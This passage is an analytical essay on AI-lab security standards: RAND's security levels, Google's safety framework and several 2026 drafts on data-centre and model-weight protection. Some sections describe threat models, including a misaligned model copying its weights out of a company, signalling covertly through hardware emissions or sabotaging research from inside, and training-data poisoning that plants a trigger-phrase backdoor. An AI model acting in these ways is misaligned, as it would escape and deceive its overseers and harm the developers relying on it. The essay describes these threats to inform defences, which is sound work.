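RAND published its separate scale for algorithmic insights three months after version 3.1 of Google's framework, so Google can't be blamed for not using it. In version 3.0, Google said it would update the framework at least once a year, but in 3.1 it promises only to review it that often. If the framework still doesn't address algorithmic insights after that review, the critics will have a stronger case, although Google could also have decided that its other policies were enough.

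### Can a level update itself?

The main reply to the critics is that a level defined by the attacker it stops doesn't go out of date. If criminal gangs learn a new way into data centres, a developer that wants to stay at SL3 has to defend against it, even if RAND never mentioned it. Google relies on this when it cites RAND's goals instead of the benchmarks, and it says it expects the measures needed for each level to "evolve substantially".

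This is a good reply about security measures. For example, RAND's SL4 list does not include checking a model's answers for hidden weights, but a developer that promised to stop OC4 attackers would still have to consider it.

The reply doesn't work for the list of things a developer protects. The goal of SL3 is to stop an OC3 attacker from stealing weights, and a developer can meet it while ignoring new ways to steal training methods. Someone has to decide that training methods need protection and add them to the scale or to the company's policy.

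It also works only partly for the attacker classes. A lone criminal with capable enough AI agents would count as OC3, so the corresponding security level would still describe the right defence. But a company's assumption about who can mount such an attack would be out of date.

Google's CBRN recommendation depends on an assumption of this kind. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a threat at the level of OC3. That was reasonable when an OC3 operation required a team of experts. If a small extremist group could download an AI model that hacked as well as that team, Google's reason for recommending less than level 3 would no longer hold. Google says it may adjust its recommendations as its understanding of the risks changes, but this wouldn't happen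 automatically, so again a person would have to notice the problem.

RAND's levels are an even worse fit for models that try to escape. Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying its own weights out of the company. But RAND's classes describe human attackers, so "level 3" doesn't specify how capable a model the measures should be able to contain. A developer could set that requirement itself, for example by naming a set of simulated networks and requiring that the model fail to copy itself out of any of them.

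### Is "generally aligned" too vague?

The opposite criticism is that Google has specified very little. "Generally aligned" could describe a company that meets RAND's goal or one that falls somewhat short. Since Google also sets the benchmarks aside, outsiders have no list to check the company against. Even for level 2+, Google names only measures that it "may include, for example".

The levels are also only recommendations. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes level 2+ as a higher standard that Google commits to, but the framework's wording is weaker. Google can go ahead with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it considers that security adequate for other reasons, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.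 For a model that could fully automate AI research, Google recommends level 4 but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

The comparison with other developers is the most worrying of these exceptions. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and both recommend level 3 but have only reached level 2. Each could cite the other's security to call its own adequate. Google has a fair point that strict security achieves less if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, none has to be the first to improve its security.

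Google also asks for less evidence about security than about its other safeguards. Before it releases a model that has reached one of the main thresholds, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards such as monitoring and refusals have made the risk acceptable. For security, the framework mentions penetration tests and other assessments but doesn't commit Google to publishing the results, so outsiders may know which security level Google recommends but not whether Google has reached it.

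thezvi makes a broader complaint about the leading laboratories, which is that they increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails badly if it doesn't. Their practical decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but "no one is willing to commit to anything".

The framework can be both too vague and too rigid, because the two criticisms concern different parts of it. Google has left itself a great deal of freedom over which measures to use and when a level applies, but the asset the framework protects has hardly changed in four versions. Neither more flexible wording nor a stricter promise to follow RAND would fix that.

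Google could make its levels easier to check without adopting RAND's lists. It could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and report whether they reached the weights. That is roughly an OC3 operation, so the test would measure the goal directly. One failed attempt would be weak evidence of security, since a team with a 30 per cent chance of success fails 70 per cent of the time, but outsiders would still learn more from it than from the phrase "generally aligned".

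### What a shared scale is good for

The best reason to have a common scale is that security against theft depends on what other companies do. Suppose five developers hold similar models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is about 41 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 35 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to about 5 per cent. Google likewise says its recommendations will work only if the entire field applies them.

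Developers can't easily coordinate if each describes security in its own terms. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of its framework, it said that an open and collaborative approach would help to establish common standards. RAND's levels already serve as a common standard to some extent. A sample framework that METR based on a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI sets the goals of RAND's SL3 as a minimum for security. A company, a regulator and a critic can all refer to SL3 and mean roughly the same class of attacker.

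A common scale also makes changes easier to follow. Anyone who knows RAND's SL2 can tell that Google raised its recommendation in 2026, even without knowing exactly what level 2+ includes. But a company's levels become harder to compare with others' as it adapts the scale. Google defined level 2+ itself, and another developer might use the same label for quite different protections. Google added the level quickly because it didn't need anyone else's agreement, but for the same reason outsiders can learn less from the label than from a RAND level.

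## New standards that revise the levels

Four documents from 2026 offer developers more detail than RAND's 2024 report. They revise its security levels or cover similar topics, and each addresses some of the objections to the levels.

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft (version 0.1) of a standard for RAND's highest level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms. In July, NIST released a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which doesn't use RAND's scale. RAND published two reports in August. One is the design for secure inference data centres, which run finished models but don't train them. The other, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), turns a single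 level into a long list of controls.

| Document | What it protects | Attackers | Form | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft standard | Weights, research, software, inputs and outputs | The strongest states (OC5) | 43 controls and a set of building rules | Isolated network, special buildings and chips, strict vetting |
| NIST draft | Models, data and the data centre's computing systems | States, criminals, insiders and AI agents, unranked | Threat analysis with general advice | No estimate |
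| Secure inference data centres | Weights, algorithms and inference data | The strongest states | Design for a facility | Fixed software, limited connectivity, restricted physical access |
| SL3 controls | Weights | Organised criminals and insiders | 262 controls | Six to 12 months of work |

### Tampering with a model without stealing it

Three of the four documents cover integrity, which RAND left out in 2024. The objection is that an attacker can do great harm to a model without copying it.

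Suppose a foreign intelligence service slips 300 documents into a developer's training text. Training on them makes the model write code with a hidden flaw whenever a request includes a certain phrase. The model passes its tests because none of them contains the phrase, and the developer uses it to work on its own security software. The developer could have met the goal of SL5 throughout, because nobody has stolen the weights.

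A limit on outgoing data does not help here, because the 300 documents enter the company. At 4 kilobytes each, they total only 1.2 megabytes.

An attacker can also alter a finished model. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that changes data stored nearby. Researchers have used these attacks on AI chips to make a model much less accurate. Even without an attacker, defective chips that passed the manufacturer's tests can miscalculate and report no error, which corrupts training or gives users bad answers.

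A state that lacked the chips to use a stolen model might prefer sabotage to theft if it wanted to hold back a rival. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names sabotage alongside theft as an immediate risk. NIST had also recognised the problem by August 2025, when it announced a separate project to adapt its security controls to AI. The project's concept paper listed risks to model integrity among those that distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025).

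Changes to a finished model are fairly easy to detect. When training ends, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, then recompute it each time a server loads the file and check that the two match. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. But this check doesn't detect poisoned training data, because the data has already affected the weights when the developer computes the first fingerprint.

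Thiergart and colleagues require developers to guard against poisoning by holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area. Software screens the data for poisoned examples and other hostile content, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that a solution needs research breakthroughs, so their draft only partly answers the integrity objection.

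That only partly excuses RAND's narrower scope in 2024. Nobody would have known how to meet a goal for integrity, but RAND thought the same of SL5 and defined it anyway.

The SL5 draft also lists availability as a goal but does little to ensure it. It advises developers to choose components they can get from more than one supplier. Its encryption devices cut the connection if they fail, which keeps data secret but interrupts work, and the draft does not settle how to provide backups for them. Guo and Tomlinson give availability much more attention. Hardware in the largest data centres fails daily or even hourly, and one failure can stop a training run that lasts weeks, so they recommend saving progress often and recomputing only the lost part.

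### An isolated network for unreleased models

The SL5 draft addresses the complaint about internal models more directly than the other three documents do. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model is more valuable for internal research than for answering customers' questions.

Such a company would do this work on what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it isn't connected to the internet or any other outside network. It can link offices and data centres in different cities. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

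This network contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of servers that hold the weights of the most dangerous models. The company trains, runs and closely studies those models only there. An enclave has to fit in a single building, and its servers run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code in it interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges.

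Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. This is a larger version of the slow server in RAND's 2024 report, and the task force relies on it to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails.

The draft gives no figure for the limit, and choosing one could be difficult. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, for a total of about 17 gigabytes of text a day. If the limit let all of that through, a thief using the whole allowance could copy a one-terabyte model in 58 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the company could set the limit ten times lower, and the theft would take about 19 months. Any monitoring of the reasoning would then have to happen inside the enclave.

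The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Developers that train across sites normally exchange updates constantly over fast cables. The draft's speculative alternative is to synchronise once a day by carrying the drives between buildings. The task force asks for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to make this unnecessary.

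### What the SL5 draft does for secrets and distillation

The draft gives algorithmic secrets less protection than weights, although it lists AI research and software among the assets to protect. Researchers work with these secrets throughout the SL5 Network, not just in the enclaves. The air gap would stop an outside hacker from downloading them directly. Beyond that, the company would rely on the physical security of its buildings and on vetting its staff.

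The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have soundproof walls and shielding against radio signals, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Linwei Ding could still have read Google's documents in such a building, but he would have had trouble uploading them to a personal account.

However, Thiergart and colleagues let developers choose which of these building rules to apply, depending on whether they are mainly worried about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, AI models acting on their own and theft of algorithms. A company could take the narrower option and still claim to follow the draft, so outsiders would need to know which option it chose to judge how well it protects its secrets. RAND's insight security levels are more specific about how to divide secrets among staff.

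The vetting rules also look hard to apply to a large research team. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and the highest is for custodians of the weights. Only people at that level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. But every computer on the SL5 Network has to be in a secure area, so most researchers would need either a clearance meant for weight custodians or an escort throughout the working day.

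The draft treats a model's outputs as an asset because a competitor could use them for distillation. It protects them by closing the SL5 Network to the public, so companies can't serve customers from it. This would have kept Alibaba from distilling any model that Anthropic never intended to sell. A company that wanted to sell a model would have to run it outside the network, and the draft doesn't explain how to protect it there.

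Guo and Tomlinson are more useful for that situation. They recommend that a data centre record customers' requests and the model's answers, screen prompts before they reach the model, and look for signs of distillation. These measures are close to what RAND suggested at SL3 and what developers already do, so they are unlikely to stop the campaigns that got past those developers.

### Misaligned models and other gaps

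Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They admit that this version of the standard includes no measures specifically against such a model, but argue that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against it. They say future versions will probably deal with the threat more directly.

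Defenses against spies overlap considerably with defenses against the model. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending the weights. The draft notes that an advanced model might send a covert message by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which is one reason to put servers in shielded racks.

But the limit only stops the model from leaving. A model could still sabotage research from inside the enclave, for example by designing experiments that give misleading results. A company would need ways to check the model's work, and the draft doesn't require any. This is a serious omission in a standard written for companies where AI does most of the research.

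The task force is open about several other gaps:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's spies without the government's help, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they can monitor employees.
- Suitable AI chips may not be ready in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, and their makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.
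- The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force isn't sure how much such a certificate is worth.

The draft covers these matters first because they take years to fix. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can tighten its password rules in six months, but it can't add a security feature to a chip that has already been made. Most of the other measures SL5 needs will have to come from existing high-security standards, and the task force hasn't yet worked out in detail how they fit together.

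### How a fixed model makes SL5 easier

RAND describes secure inference data centres as SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. Two years earlier, its researchers had thought SL5 was out of reach.

The two views are compatible because an inference centre is much easier to secure. It runs a finished model on software that doesn't change, so its engineers can remove every feature the model doesn't need. They can then use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component does exactly what its specification requires. For example, they could prove that a link between two parts of the centre accepts only messages of a certain form. Researchers who rewrite their code every day couldn't redo such proofs after every change.

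The design also protects the data that passes through the model, which addresses some of the concern about customers' conversations, and it aims for integrity as well as secrecy. However, a centre that only runs models doesn't need the secrets of how the company trained them. Those stay with the researchers, who would need some other protection. The centre also can't repair a model that somebody poisoned during training, and would run it as specified.

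The restrictions would probably be too limiting for a commercial chatbot, because millions of people need to reach it from ordinary phones and its developer updates the software often. A government office that uses one model for a narrow purpose could accept far less flexibility.

### From a level to a list of controls

RAND's SL3 report addresses a different complaint, that a promise such as Google's "generally aligned with RAND SL N" is too vague to check. RAND proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors it considers highly feasible, and expects that a developer could phase in the controls over six to 12 months.

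RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that US government agencies and many of their contractors use. The SL5 draft is also based on it. Many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks for organisations to fill in. One entry requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues direct developers to focus on operations involving the most dangerous models or the keys that protect them, and they require one of the two people to be a weight custodian. Security specialists call a set of such additions an overlay. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what it would have to add.

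An auditor can check the 262 controls one by one, and a developer can report which ones it has in place. This is an improvement on a general promise, but the total could mislead, because a company with 255 of the controls might still lack the one that stops an engineer acting alone from copying the weights. Even having all 262 wouldn't prove that the company could stop an OC3 attacker.

The timetable looks demanding but feasible. A company would have to introduce about five controls a week to finish in a year, or ten a week to finish in six months, though it probably has some of them already. Attackers would improve meanwhile, so a company that took the full year would need to check before finishing whether the 31 attack vectors were still the right ones.

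The list still covers only weights, so it doesn't address the criticism that the levels protect too narrow a set of assets. RAND had published its insight security levels a month earlier, and a company that wants to protect both weights and secrets will have to use both documents.

### Security in a rented data centre

Many AI companies rent some of their computers from cloud providers, so part of their security depends on those providers. This is one reason Guo and Tomlinson start from the data centre. They divide its computing systems into four zones: one for running models, one for storing data, one for outside users to connect through and one for administrators.

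They describe a "trust dilemma" among the three parties that share a centre. Customers want their data to stay private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights and algorithms, and the operator must guard against malicious code from either. For instance, if the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the previous one left there. A developer's security level doesn't by itself determine which of the three has to prevent this.

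Guo and Tomlinson list a broader range of threats than RAND's levels cover, including distillation, poisoned data and attempts to overload a model with requests. They also count AI agents as possible insiders. Some of the most serious threats involve firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath a computer's operating system. Many servers have a small extra processor that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely. An attacker who takes over this processor may be able to plant code that survives even if the company wipes the server and reinstalls all its software.

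The draft covers many of the neglected threats but gives few details on how to deal with them. It doesn't rank attackers or define levels, so anyone who followed its advice still wouldn't know whether a data centre could keep out a criminal gang, let alone a state. It also leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, although it discusses supply chain attacks and insiders.

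NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and may change the text in response. Even a final version would only be a basis for later guidelines. Companies are free to ignore it for now, but the law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects it to shape what the government and commercial customers ask for in contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Wiley also points out that the draft puts more of the burden on data centre operators than on the other two parties, which might be a problem for operators that don't control how a customer uses its model.

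### Whether detail makes a standard harder to change

A detailed list of controls can be easier to revise than a level, because replacing one control leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if checking a model's answers for hidden weights proves useful, RAND could add that check to a list for SL4 without redefining SL4, and companies could see exactly what had changed.

The list also needs updating when NIST revises the catalogue it came from. Thiergart and colleagues quote the 2020 edition, although their bibliography includes the announcement of a revision in August 2025. Once companies have written control numbers into their contracts and audit software, even a small correction creates work for many people.

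Buildings and chips are even harder to change. A company that builds its secure areas to stop the theft of weights, then decides that algorithms matter just as much, may have to rebuild the walls. The critics' worry about fixed references is therefore strongest at SL5. But waiting for a settled standard is also risky, because a developer that starts too late won't have SL5 when it needs it.

The SL5 draft is detailed, but it doesn't specify the limit on data leaving an enclave, so two companies could both follow it with limits that differ a hundredfold. Leaving the limit open is sensible because a larger model can tolerate a higher one, but outsiders couldn't judge the protection unless each company disclosed its limit and the size of its model.

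*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a method that might make such standards easier to maintain. The paper applies STPA, a safety engineering technique, to an AI data centre that has to withstand attacks by states. Engineers first decide which losses they can't accept, then work out how the system could allow those losses and what would prevent them. They can include a corrupted model among the losses from the start. They also record why each control exists, which helps when attacks change. The method depends on people who know the system well, and Comer and Young found that it needed a skilled facilitator.

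### Whether any developer has adopted them

No AI developer appears to have publicly committed to any of the four documents. The strongest sign of interest is the SL5 draft's acknowledgements, which include OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

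It is early to expect more, since a company that started on the SL3 controls the day RAND published them would finish between February and August 2027. Some companies may also have many of the controls already, because the government requires its contractors to follow much of NIST's catalogue. These companies could be close to meeting the list without having said so.

AI companies' published policies do not yet reflect the view that more than model weights needs protecting. METR compared 12 developers' policies and labelled the security element they share "Model Weight Security". By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists proprietary algorithms and training data alongside weights as the assets that make AI data centres valuable.

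SL5 may be too expensive for companies to adopt voluntarily. A developer that moved its research onto an isolated network would work more slowly than rivals that didn't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo therefore proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND has studied how other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, get companies to follow security standards, and its examples are regimes that enforce those standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working prototypes and joint research with government agencies among the project's aims.

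A developer that intends to reach SL5 by 2028 will have to negotiate with chip makers and start building secure facilities well before then. Contracts with chip makers and builders would be better evidence of adoption than a new footnote in its safety framework.
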